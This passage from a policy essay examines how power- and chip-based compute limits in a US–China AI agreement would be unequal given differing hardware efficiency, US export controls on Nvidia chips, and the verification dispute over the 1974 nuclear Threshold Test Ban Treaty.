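| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 12,600 | 8 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT cabinets | 3,000 | 34 MW |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin racks | 28,000 | 3.6 MW |

With 2025 machines, a Chinese project reaches the detection limit at 43% of the computing speed of an American project at the same limit. With the newer machines, it does so at about 11%. With either generation, a project of 10,000 H100-equivalents would be above the limit in China and below it in the United States.

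The amount of training an American developer could do below the limit has also grown. At 40% utilization, 10 MW of Vera Rubin racks would complete about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP of 8-bit training in 90 days. That is ten times what 10 MW of CloudMatrix machines would complete in 16-bit arithmetic, and more than the revoked American executive order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.

Any power trigger has the same bias, even one set far above the detection limit, because a developer with efficient chips can do much more of what the trigger is supposed to prevent before crossing it. In MIRI's terms, such a line can be monitored and communicated, but it does not meet the first condition equally for both countries.

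### False alarm and false calm

If both governments treated any site above 100 MW as a threat, a Chinese site with 110 MW of CloudMatrix machines would exceed the limit with about 60,000 H100-equivalents. An American site with 90 MW of GB200 racks would stay below it with about 113,000. The Chinese cluster would alarm the United States, while the American one would not alarm China despite being almost twice as fast. With Ascend 950DT cabinets at the Chinese site and Vera Rubin racks at the American one, the American cluster would be nearly eight times as fast.

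DeepSeek's planned data center in Inner Mongolia would draw about 250 MW. xAI's Colossus is equivalent to 275,000 H200s. The H200 uses about as much power as the H100, roughly one kilowatt per chip, so that many would draw about 275 MW. An observer who looked only at power would rate the two sites almost equal, although Colossus is more than three times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic.

An intelligence agency could correct for the hardware. Chinese analysts know that American developers use Nvidia chips and could apply a lower power limit to American sites. The correction is riskier for American analysts, because a Chinese site may contain smuggled or licensed Nvidia chips. If they assumed a site held Huawei's CloudMatrix machines when it actually held Nvidia's GB200 racks, they would underestimate its speed by a factor of 2.3. A cautious government would therefore assume that Chinese sites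 use Nvidia chips, which would again cause false alarms about sites that use Huawei's.

These errors add to others that any outside observer would make. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, gives an example in which China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and American officials mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Officials could also make the opposite mistake and miss a better algorithm or model architecture, as many American officials did before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The article recommends watching algorithms, data efficiency, talent and energy as well as chips and data centers.

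More indicators would help against the second mistake, but they would not reassure a government that fears acting too late. Each side may expect the other to attack once it suspects a breakthrough, and so attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but argue that the risk comes from the race for superintelligence and exists whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. That is a fair point, but a power trigger would add an error of its own, because it would direct suspicion at the less efficient country.

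### China's advantage in electricity

Patel and colleagues argued in April 2025 that China is not short of electricity. If so, the inefficiency of its chips matters less. Coal has supplied most of China's growth in generation, but the country also has the world's largest solar, wind and hydroelectric capacity and leads in building nuclear plants. They describe adding to the grid as "a lost muscle" in the United States, where developers commonly complain that the supply of power limits them.

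Huawei's chips would need little electricity on a national scale. If all 1.5 million chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026 drew 1.5 kW each, they would need about 2.3 gigawatts (GW). Since 2011, China has added more than 1,000 GW of capacity, as much as the entire US grid. At that average rate of over 70 GW a year, it adds 2.3 GW in less than two weeks. Solar and wind plants produce at full power only part of the time, but even if only a quarter of the added capacity counted, two months would be enough. The electricity bill would also be small compared with the price of the chips.

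China would need many more chips, not just more electricity, to catch up. To match one gigawatt of Vera Rubin racks, it would need about 9.4 GW of Ascend 950DT cabinets. China could probably supply that power, but the cabinets would contain 6 million chips, about nineteen times the number of 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. A generous limit on the total electric power each country uses for AI would therefore not constrain China for now.

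A power trigger for individual sites could constrain China much sooner, because Huawei's large linked machines draw a lot of power in one place. A developer with a stock of Ascend chips could use China's plentiful electricity to build one very large cluster, as DeepSeek plans to do, but a power trigger would make that dangerous. American developers would lose less, because a shortage of grid power already gives them reason to get as much computing as they can from each megawatt.

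An American strategist might regard this as an advantage of the trigger. The United States leads in chips and China in electricity, and a limit on power restrains the country that could otherwise expand faster. If Huawei's production grew as quickly as in Epoch's most optimistic scenario, China's grid would become a greater asset, and a power trigger would restrain China more.

### Whether a threat has to look fair

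A government that threatens sabotage can set a limit without its rival's agreement. It could even set different limits for the two countries, or accept none for itself. Whether fairness matters depends on what the threat is meant to achieve. A state can destroy a data center if it has the means, but to persuade another government not to build one, it must also convince that government that complying will keep it safe and that its rival will not use the pause to pull ahead.

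A biased trigger makes the second part difficult. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, argue that halting a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so a determined state may as well continue. This argument is stronger if the limit stops Chinese projects first. If China's government complied, it would lose its own cluster while a faster American one stayed within the limit.

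Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence is useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would leave less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions. A power trigger undermines the inference about intentions, because China might protect a cluster if it considered the threshold unfair or feared an attack on a harmless site. The United States would then learn little about China's intentions and could easily misjudge them.

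Protecting AI projects from sabotage could also make a conflict more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone and would be dangerously unstable. China would be more exposed to such strikes. Large data centers give off too much heat to be put underground easily, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, and China's less efficient chips give off more heat for the same computation. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes energy infrastructure among the possible targets, and China would also need more of that infrastructure for the same computation.

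MIRI doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers can restore an earlier saved version of a model, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other, but both kept developing AI more slowly. If sabotage only delays a project, deterrence also requires punishment or some benefit for complying. Such a benefit is credible only if the rules do not appear designed to keep one side behind.

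The legitimacy of the threat is also disputed. Rehman and colleagues call it "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider it self-defence against a state that seeks complete dominance, and expect international norms to become more accepting as governments understand the danger. Self-defence is a reasonable justification if the target is close to dominance. But an attack on a Chinese site with 60,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to justify while American sites with twice as many continued to operate, and other governments would probably see it as protecting an American lead.

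Strong states have often maintained one-sided threats. The United States could damage Iran's nuclear programme, Hendrycks and Khoja's example, whether or not Iran thought American policy was fair. But China is a nuclear power and can attack American data centers in return. It can also choose its own trigger. If Beijing wanted to match the computing power of 100 MW of Ascend 950DT cabinets in China, it would have to set the limit for Vera Rubin racks in the United States at about 11 MW. The largest American sites already far exceed that, so China would have to act at once or show that its threat was empty.

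The two governments could reduce the problem by defining their red lines in terms of computing speed or the activity they fear, and treating a high power reading only as a reason to ask for an explanation. Mutual inspections could then establish how much computation a site gets from each megawatt, much as American and Soviet negotiators sought to calibrate seismic readings of nuclear tests. But inspections would require consent, which the threat was supposed to make unnecessary. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to develop into agreed verification anyway, but a government is less likely to agree to verification after years of being subject to a trigger it considers unfair.

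Other strategists would rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasize resilience, and want to deter conflict without disrupting American technological progress. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack the rival's data centers early, and so less need to guess from their cooling equipment what is happening inside. China would still have to believe it could withstand an American lead, which Frelinger and Mueller's strategy does not try to limit.

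## American export rules as an unequal limit

The United States already limits China's computing through export rules, without threatening sabotage or signing a treaty. The rules apply compute thresholds to China, which has no vote on them. The United States also claims authority over chips that foreign companies make with American technology, including those that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan. Chinese negotiators would bring their experience of these rules to any talks about a limit for both countries.

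### From the speed of chips to their number

The first rule, issued in October 2022, restricted chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. A fast chip with slower connections could still go to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap a year later. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the bureau dropped connection speed as a criterion and adopted total processing performance (TPP) instead. It also added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor. According to the National Law Review (2023), a chip that exceeded the threshold for either measure needed a licence.

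The density threshold is meant to stop buyers from making up for slow chips by using more of them. If a designer cuts a restricted chip in half, each half has half the TPP but the same density. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, another law firm's summary, quotes the bureau's aim of stopping customers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". Density is also closely related to energy efficiency, because smaller transistors both save energy and fit more computation into each square millimetre. The chips that China could still buy freely therefore tended to be inefficient.

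Neither threshold in the American export rules limited how many permitted chips China could buy. A treaty limit on the number of chips would restrict quantity but not the speed of each chip. If both applied at once, their effects would multiply, because the export rules would keep each Chinese chip slow and the treaty would stop China from using more chips to compensate.

In December 2025, President Trump changed direction and announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the H200's TPP at almost ten times the existing threshold. The H200 is also almost six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules.

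The case-by-case review introduced in January 2026 kept the old thresholds but ended the presumption that officials would refuse sales of chips such as the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters to certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. Buyers must screen remote users, and military use is forbidden. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment. The Center for a New American Security's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) points out that bringing the chips from Taiwan to the United States for testing lets the government collect its 25% as an import tariff rather than an export tax, which the US Constitution forbids.

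### The cap on H200 sales

The January rule also limits quantity. For each product, the total TPP that an exporter sells to China cannot exceed half the total sold for use in the United States since the product's launch. Every H200 has the same TPP, so China may buy at most one for every two sold for use in the United States.

CNAS calculated the resulting limit as follows:

**2 million H200s sold × 85% for use in the United States × 50% = 850,000 H200s**

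The first two figures are estimates. CNAS inferred the number of H200s from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100 and the H200. The 85% is roughly America's share of all AI computing outside China in early 2025, not a measured share of H200s. If only 70% of H200s stayed in the United States, the cap would be 700,000.

Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) write in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that the rule could allow as many as 2 million sales. If these were all H200s, American buyers would have to purchase 4 million, twice CNAS's estimate of worldwide sales. The 2 million figure is closer to CNAS's total of 2.3 million H200-equivalents, which assumes the government licenses every eligible chip, including H100s and several AMD products.

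CNAS estimated that Chinese factories would produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, and described the full allowance of 850,000 H200s as about twice that. Epoch later estimated Huawei's output alone at 880,000 H100-equivalents. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the full allowance would more than triple China's supply of new computing power by CNAS's estimate and roughly double it by Epoch's.

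The cap does not keep the two countries' total computing at two to one. It leaves out Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, which China may not buy, and American customers have largely moved on from the H200. If American computing keeps roughly tripling each year, as CNAS expects it might, a fixed number of H200s will matter less each year. But the US government can approve sales above the cap or extend the same percentage to Blackwells. Extending it would give China far more computing, because China's allowance would then grow with American purchases of much better chips.

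### What reached China

China restricted some Nvidia chips more tightly than the United States did. Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20 and another scaled-down Nvidia chip in 2025, according to IFP. CNAS reports that in January 2026, Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, while the government told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. The government published no formal ban on the H200, which made the policy easy to adjust.

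By August, China was issuing import licences case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the American licences allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips but required most of each allowance to stay outside mainland China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites Reuters reports that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers and that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. Another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

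Even if all ten companies had each received 10,000 chips, the total would be 100,000, or 12% of the cap that CNAS calculated. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips stored there presumably count toward the cap too. Including them would bring the total to 700,000, still below the cap. American law allowed more H200s than China was willing to let in, so the American cap did not limit exports in 2026.

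These reports are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending on 25 October, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this may include chips other than the H200. At about $31,000 each, the 2025 price of an H100, $2.4 billion would buy some 77,000 chips. If the figure of 600,000 is right, most of those chips must have been sold in earlier quarters or not yet recorded as sales.

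On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping these products to China. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia also left Chinese data center revenue out of its forecast. As a partial explanation, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that China had largely refused to accept delivery even before the halt (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026).

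### A threshold for rented computing

Chinese companies that could not buy the best Nvidia chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centers in Malaysia, Singapore and neighboring countries imported large numbers of chips and sold computing time to China. In November 2026 the United States restricted this trade too. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

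The new rule is the closest American equivalent to a treaty limit on clusters. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send chips to any data center in the world that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP. Linked data centers count as one. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold equals 758 H100s, or about 86 Nvidia Rubins, which fill slightly more than one rack. At 40% utilization, 758 H100s would need more than a year to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, so a Chinese company that stays below the threshold cannot rent enough computing to train a leading model quickly.

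A limit in TPP treats slow and fast chips alike, as a treaty limit in H100-equivalents would. It is unequal because it does not cover American companies, which can rent any amount of computing power in the same building. The bureau also maintains that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, although the National Law Review points out that the rule of that year did not expressly mention it. A Chinese company that followed the published text could therefore learn three years later that its supplier had broken American law.

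### The American case

The bureau's main argument is military. In its 2023 rule, it warned that advanced chips help to develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, partly by training AI models that improve their design. It accused China of seeking such chips with the goal of "surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies". A state does not have to wait until a rival has built a weapon to stop selling it the chips that would help.

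American officials could in principle allow sales only to civilian buyers, and the January rule does exclude military users. CNAS considers this exclusion almost unenforceable, because chips can change hands inside China and Chinese law requires companies to help the armed forces. It cites a finding by Feldgoise's center that, among organizations that won several AI contracts from the Chinese military, nearly three quarters were civilian firms with no declared state ownership. If officials cannot separate the two kinds of buyer, they can reduce military use only by limiting total sales.

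A broader argument is that the United States should stay ahead in AI. Before 2022, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan, American governments usually aimed for a relative advantage of one or two generations in important technologies. The Biden administration abandoned this aim, and Jake Sullivan, its national security adviser, said that in some technologies the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The Trump administration has moved back towards a relative advantage and reportedly plans to sell chips about 18 months behind the best.

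Phillips-Robins and Tan would define the advantage by total computing power. They put the present ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 in America's favour and suggest a target of 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, would allow sales only while the ratio is at least 10 to 1. If the United States had 12 million H100-equivalents and China had 1 million, Moolenaar's rule would let China import 200,000 more. If Huawei made those 200,000 chips instead, China could import none.

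A US government that wants a fixed ratio of American to Chinese computing can accept a treaty that limits both countries, as long as the treaty sets that ratio. But if it wants the largest possible lead, it loses something under any limit on its own computing, and can accept one only if it fears unrestricted AI more than Chinese competition.

### The Chinese case

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the November rule by promising countermeasures to "firmly safeguard national sovereignty, security, and development interests". The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, complained that the rule "sets everyone back in China". These remarks contain two objections: that the United States discriminates against Chinese companies and that it denies China the means to develop.

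The argument that American export rules discriminate rests on how the November rule treats foreign data centers. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries with a high risk of smuggling, but largely exempts American-headquartered buyers. A Chinese company that wanted to design medicines in Malaysia might need American permission for its supplier's chips, while an American competitor could do identical work without it. The test is where the parent company is headquartered, so the Chinese company could not pass it through good conduct. American officials wrote the rule mainly with China in mind, and no other country it covers is a comparable rival in AI, though they could reply that it applies to 22 countries under US arms embargoes as well as Macau.

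The claim that the export rules deny China development is easiest to argue from American documents. In the January rule, the bureau listed the need to "maintain the United States' technological superiority" among its objectives. Even if China allowed inspections and kept its AI companies away from its armed forces, it would not meet that objective unless it also remained behind. A complaint about being kept behind is much stronger than one about lost sales or higher prices, since AI may affect medicine, industry and education as well as weapons.

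China can also apply the military argument to the United States. The Pentagon has contracts worth up to $800 million with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to CNAS. If links between civilian developers and the armed forces justify limiting a country's computing, they would justify limiting America's too. An American official would have to argue that the United States uses military power more responsibly, or that every state may refuse to arm its rivals. The second argument is easier to defend, but it gives China no reason to regard the limit as fair.

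### Does it matter who caused the inefficiency?

A Chinese negotiator could use this history to oppose an equal limit on chips or electric power. Export controls deprived China of efficient chips, so an equal limit would give it less computing than the United States, which would then benefit twice from its own policy. The argument appeals to the familiar principle that nobody should profit from a disadvantage they have wrongly imposed on someone else.

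The argument that American export rules make equal compute limits unfair to China must show both that the rules contribute to China's disadvantage in chip efficiency and that this contribution is wrong. One way to estimate the contribution is to ask what China could do with H200s, which Washington has offered to license. The table shows the speed, in exaFLOP/s of 8-bit arithmetic, that each kind of chip would provide under two equal limits. The calculations use the same ratings as those for Huawei's and Nvidia's machines and assume that each H200 uses one kilowatt, including cooling. The power figures for the other chips exclude cooling, so the H200 would do slightly better if all the figures were measured the same way.

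| Chips installed | Limit of 10,000 chips | Limit of 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 10 | 59 |
| Nvidia H200 | 20 | 198 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 175 | 555 |

If the United States used Rubins, China could reduce the gap under the chip limit from 17.5 to 8.8 by replacing its Ascends with H200s. Most of the gap therefore comes from Washington's refusal to sell newer chips. Under the power limit, H200s would reduce the gap from 9.4 to 2.8, a larger improvement than switching from H200s to Rubins would then bring. Beijing's import policy therefore causes a good part of China's disadvantage under a power limit, provided the United States is willing to deliver the H200s.

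The actual disadvantage is also smaller for any developer that has obtained better chips illegally. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting their developers trained them on Blackwells. China could hardly use those chips to reach a treaty limit unless it declared them.

Defenders of the controls can reply that China chose self-reliance. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, notes that China's effort to build its own AI supply chain long predates the American chip restrictions. That is a good reason not to blame Washington entirely for China's reliance on its own chips, but Chinese developers still bought Nvidia chips when they could. Phillips-Robins and Tan think DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on chips imported before the 2023 controls took effect. The controls also made self-reliance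 more attractive. Phillips-Robins, who advised the US Commerce Secretary under Biden, points out that officials can revoke a licence "with the stroke of a pen", so a government that has lost its supply before may reasonably prefer worse chips whose supply it controls.

According to the security argument, the United States did nothing wrong by refusing to sell the chips if they would have strengthened a hostile army. A country may refuse to sell missiles for the same reason. This argument is persuasive for the period without an agreement, but less so once both countries have accepted limits and inspections that reduce the danger. The United States has also licensed sales of H200s, which makes it harder to present every restriction as necessary. In a Bureau of Industry and Security announcement (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler defended the sales by saying they would "strengthen the American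 technology ecosystem", which is partly a commercial aim.

A more pragmatic reply is that every treaty starts from existing positions, since negotiators who tried to correct centuries of wrongs between governments would never finish. China might therefore accept an unequal limit if the treaty still left it better off than having no treaty. But if negotiators always take the starting position as given, each government has an incentive to weaken the other before talks begin. Washington could tighten its export controls to obtain a better ratio, and Beijing could restrict rare earth exports to force a concession.

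China can therefore reasonably object to a limit on chips or megawatts, but the argument about causes does not entitle it to equal computing in every respect. Even if the United States acquired its lead legitimately, that would not necessarily give it a right to a treaty that enlarges the lead. Limiting total FLOP would address much of China's objection without requiring either government to admit fault. The United States could also offer to sell China the extra chips it would need to reach the limit.

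### Chip sales as compensation

Licensed sales would let negotiators keep the same numerical compute limit for both countries while correcting some of the inequality in the hardware. They would also help inspectors, who would know the buyer and quantity of each shipment. CNAS recommends checking the location of exported chips and reports that Nvidia has developed technology that begins to make this possible.

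The kind of chip the United States exports matters as much as the number. Phillips-Robins and Tan would match American exports to the best chip China can make in commercially relevant quantities. These exports might relieve a shortage, but under a limit on the number of chips they would not offset China's disadvantage, because they would be no faster than Huawei's chips. Under a power limit, they would help only if they used less electricity than Huawei's. H200s would help China more under either limit, and Rubins would help even more, but Washington would be reluctant to sell China its best chips.

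IFP objects that sales add to China's total computing. Chinese factories cannot meet demand, so companies would buy American chips as well as every chip that Huawei could make. IFP estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing from chips made in 2026 as China would. With unrestricted H200 sales, the ratio could fall to between 1.2 and 6.7. These ratios cover a single year's production, whereas the ratio of about 10 to 1 includes chips already installed.

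Each chip sold to China would probably add less than one chip to the country's total. Phillips-Robins expects that if China bought only a few hundred thousand H200s, many would replace chips that its developers would otherwise have smuggled or rented abroad. Beijing's restrictions also suggest that it fears H200s would replace some of Huawei's chips, since it would otherwise have little reason to keep them in Hong Kong. But the general objection is sound as long as no agreement limits the total.

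The effect of selling chips to China under a treaty would depend on what the treaty limited. Suppose each country could have 2 million H100-equivalents and China had 1 million. Selling China 500,000 H200s would bring it closer to the limit but could not take it beyond. If the treaty instead limited each training run to 10^26 FLOP, the same sales would add a great deal of computing that the treaty did not control. At 40% utilization, the 500,000 chips could complete 15 runs of that size every 90 days.

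China has its own reasons to doubt the offer. Under the present system, it would pay a 25% charge on the chips it received as compensation, and the United States could stop deliveries whenever relations worsened. A treaty could remove the charge and commit both governments to a delivery schedule, but China might still prefer equipment to make its own chips. Beijing left 600,000 chips in Hong Kong while Chinese companies were short of computing power, which suggests that it values an independent chip industry more than a quick increase in capacity.

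## The 1974 nuclear test limit and unequal seismic readings

If the United States and China agreed on the same limit in FLOP/s, each would have to judge the other's compliance from outside, partly by the electric power its data centers use. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with nuclear tests. In July 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbids both countries from testing weapons underground with yields above 150 kilotons. A kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kilotons. Each country had to infer the other's yields from seismic waves, but an explosion of the same yield produced stronger waves at the main Soviet test site than at the American one.

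*On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a recollection from the Soviet side, describes how diplomats wrote the 1974 treaty in about three weeks and left a blank space for the two leaders to fill in the limit. The two governments took another sixteen years to agree on how to check compliance.

### Why Soviet explosions looked larger

Seismologists describe the strength of an explosion by its magnitude. They usually calculate it from the first waves to arrive, called P waves, which travel through the Earth's interior as sound travels through air. The scale is logarithmic, so an increase of one unit means waves ten times as high.

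The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains why the two sites differed. The Nevada site lies in a geologically young region, where moving tectonic plates have left the deep rock unusually hot and perhaps partly molten. This rock absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold, solid rock, which transmits seismic waves well.

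Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula for each site, drawn from earlier research. Y is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10:

**Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log Y**

**Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log Y**

Suppose the Soviet Union tested a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude would be 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.08. An American analyst who used the Nevada formula would calculate log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, or about 467 kilotons. The test would be legal, but the analyst's estimate would be more than three times the limit.

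American analysts corrected for this difference by subtracting a fixed amount from Soviet magnitudes before calculating the yield. The table uses the two formulas above to show the yield they would calculate for a 150-kiloton Soviet test with different corrections.

| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Apparent yield |
|---|---|
| None | 467 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 264 kilotons |
| 0.3 | 199 kilotons |
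| 0.35 | 173 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 150 kilotons |

The US government's formula was secret, so these figures are not its estimates. But they show how much the estimated yield depended on a small correction. Changing the correction by 0.1 magnitude units changes the estimate by about a third, enough to make a legal test look like a violation.

### The accusations of cheating

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation" of the treaty. Supporters of this claim made two main arguments. First, several Soviet tests had higher magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons. Second, the largest explosions at Semipalatinsk had grown markedly about two years after the treaty was signed, so if the Soviets had tested up to the limit in those first two years, the later tests must have exceeded it.

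The argument from magnitudes depended on how much the readings were corrected for differences in rock. In *Physics Today*, the geophysicist Evernden and the defense analyst Marsh (1987) explained that geological differences affected readings from both Soviet test sites, Semipalatinsk and Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. Panels of seismologists advising the U.S. government had repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and the government had raised it several times over the previous decade, each time lowering the estimated yields of past Soviet tests.

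Seismologists could estimate the correction without knowing any Soviet yields, because an explosion also produces waves that travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock deep under Nevada. For explosions with equally strong surface waves, P-wave magnitudes were 0.3 to 0.4 units lower in Nevada than at the Soviet site. This estimate could be wrong because explosions also release natural stress in the rock, which distorts the surface waves. The Office of Technology Assessment said that the stress release leaves a recognizable trace in other seismic waves, so analysts can detect it and reduce its effect.

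The growth in Soviet explosions may also have had an innocent explanation, which is that the Soviet Union moved its larger tests from Novaya Zemlya to Semipalatinsk. It had also offered to let American specialists measure explosions at its site. This would have been a strange offer from a government that had cheated, because the measurements would have allowed the Americans to estimate the size of its past tests more accurately.

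The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that Soviet testing was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed the limit, but so did about as many American tests when analysts applied the same method. Random error makes about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons seem slightly larger, so some readings above the limit were expected. Using a correction of 0.35, the seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues estimated the six largest explosions at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986 at 140 to 176 kilotons, with an average of 153.

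Statistical studies at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also found that the Soviets were observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons. Livermore designed American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to excuse Soviet tests, which makes its finding more persuasive. A Livermore official reported the finding to the Senate two weeks before the administration repeated its accusation.

### Random errors and errors in the correction

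The Defense Department told the Senate in 1987 that seismic estimates were accurate only to within a factor of two, so a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this misleading. Even with that uncertainty, the chance that a 300-kiloton test would register at 150 or less was under 1 in 40. The chance that two such tests would both do so was about 1 in 1,600, so a government that cheated repeatedly could expect to be caught.

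This reassurance applies only to random errors, which vary from one test to the next. A mistaken correction for the rock shifts every estimate in the same direction. Further tests don't reveal this error, and combining several kinds of seismic waves doesn't remove it. Three independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, together give an estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.5 only if the remaining error is random. To find the right correction, the two countries needed to measure explosions whose yields they knew.

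The two governments had at least agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because nobody can predict a bomb's yield exactly. Either side could still ask for consultations. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the limit to a speed limit that police enforce with some allowance for faulty speedometers. By that standard, a reading would indicate a likely violation only once it reached about 180 to 190 kilotons.

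### Joint measurements

The 1974 negotiators had foreseen part of the problem. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the original protocol restricted tests to designated sites and required both countries to exchange geological data, including the rock's density, its water content and the depth of the water table. *Telegram 171545 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts* said the two countries would also exchange the yields of a limited number of explosions. Analysts could then compare these yields with the magnitudes they had recorded and correct their formulas.

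But the two governments would exchange data only once the treaty was in force, and the Senate withheld its consent partly because it doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields. The data that might have persuaded senators would therefore arrive only after they had approved the treaty. Even ratification would not have resolved their doubt, because the protocol gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported. In 1976 both governments announced that they would observe the limit even though the treaty was not in force.

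In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made some progress without the two governments. It agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' test sites, where American and Soviet scientists would work together and publish the data. The stations could show how well the local rock carried seismic waves, but they could not independently establish the yield of an explosion.

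The Reagan administration proposed a more direct method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how fast the cable shortens. This speed and the properties of the rock give the yield to within a factor of about 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. Because the method does not depend on how well the deep rock carries seismic waves to distant stations, it can provide the known yields needed to correct the seismic formula.

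The two governments tried this in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. American specialists measured a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk, and Soviet specialists measured an American one in Nevada. Seismic stations also recorded both explosions, so the experts could compare the seismic measurements with the on-site ones.

New protocols followed in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December, according to FAS. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the new terms provided for both seismic and on-site shock-wave measurements of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and on-site inspections above 35 kilotons. This was more than the Office of Technology Assessment had thought technically necessary. It had expected seismic readings to become as accurate as CORRTEX once a few explosions had been measured on site, after which foreign technicians would not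 need to be there. But the American government had publicly accused the Soviets of cheating, so it had reason to want its own instruments at the site.

### Kilotons and computing speed

Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton cap as a precedent for the training ceilings in their draft treaty. They argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over vague wording, but this limit still led to a long dispute over measurement. It did limit yield, which was the quantity that mattered to both governments. If the 1974 treaty had instead capped seismic magnitude at 5.68, the reading for a 150-kiloton test in Nevada, the Soviet Union could have tested only up to about 44 kilotons.

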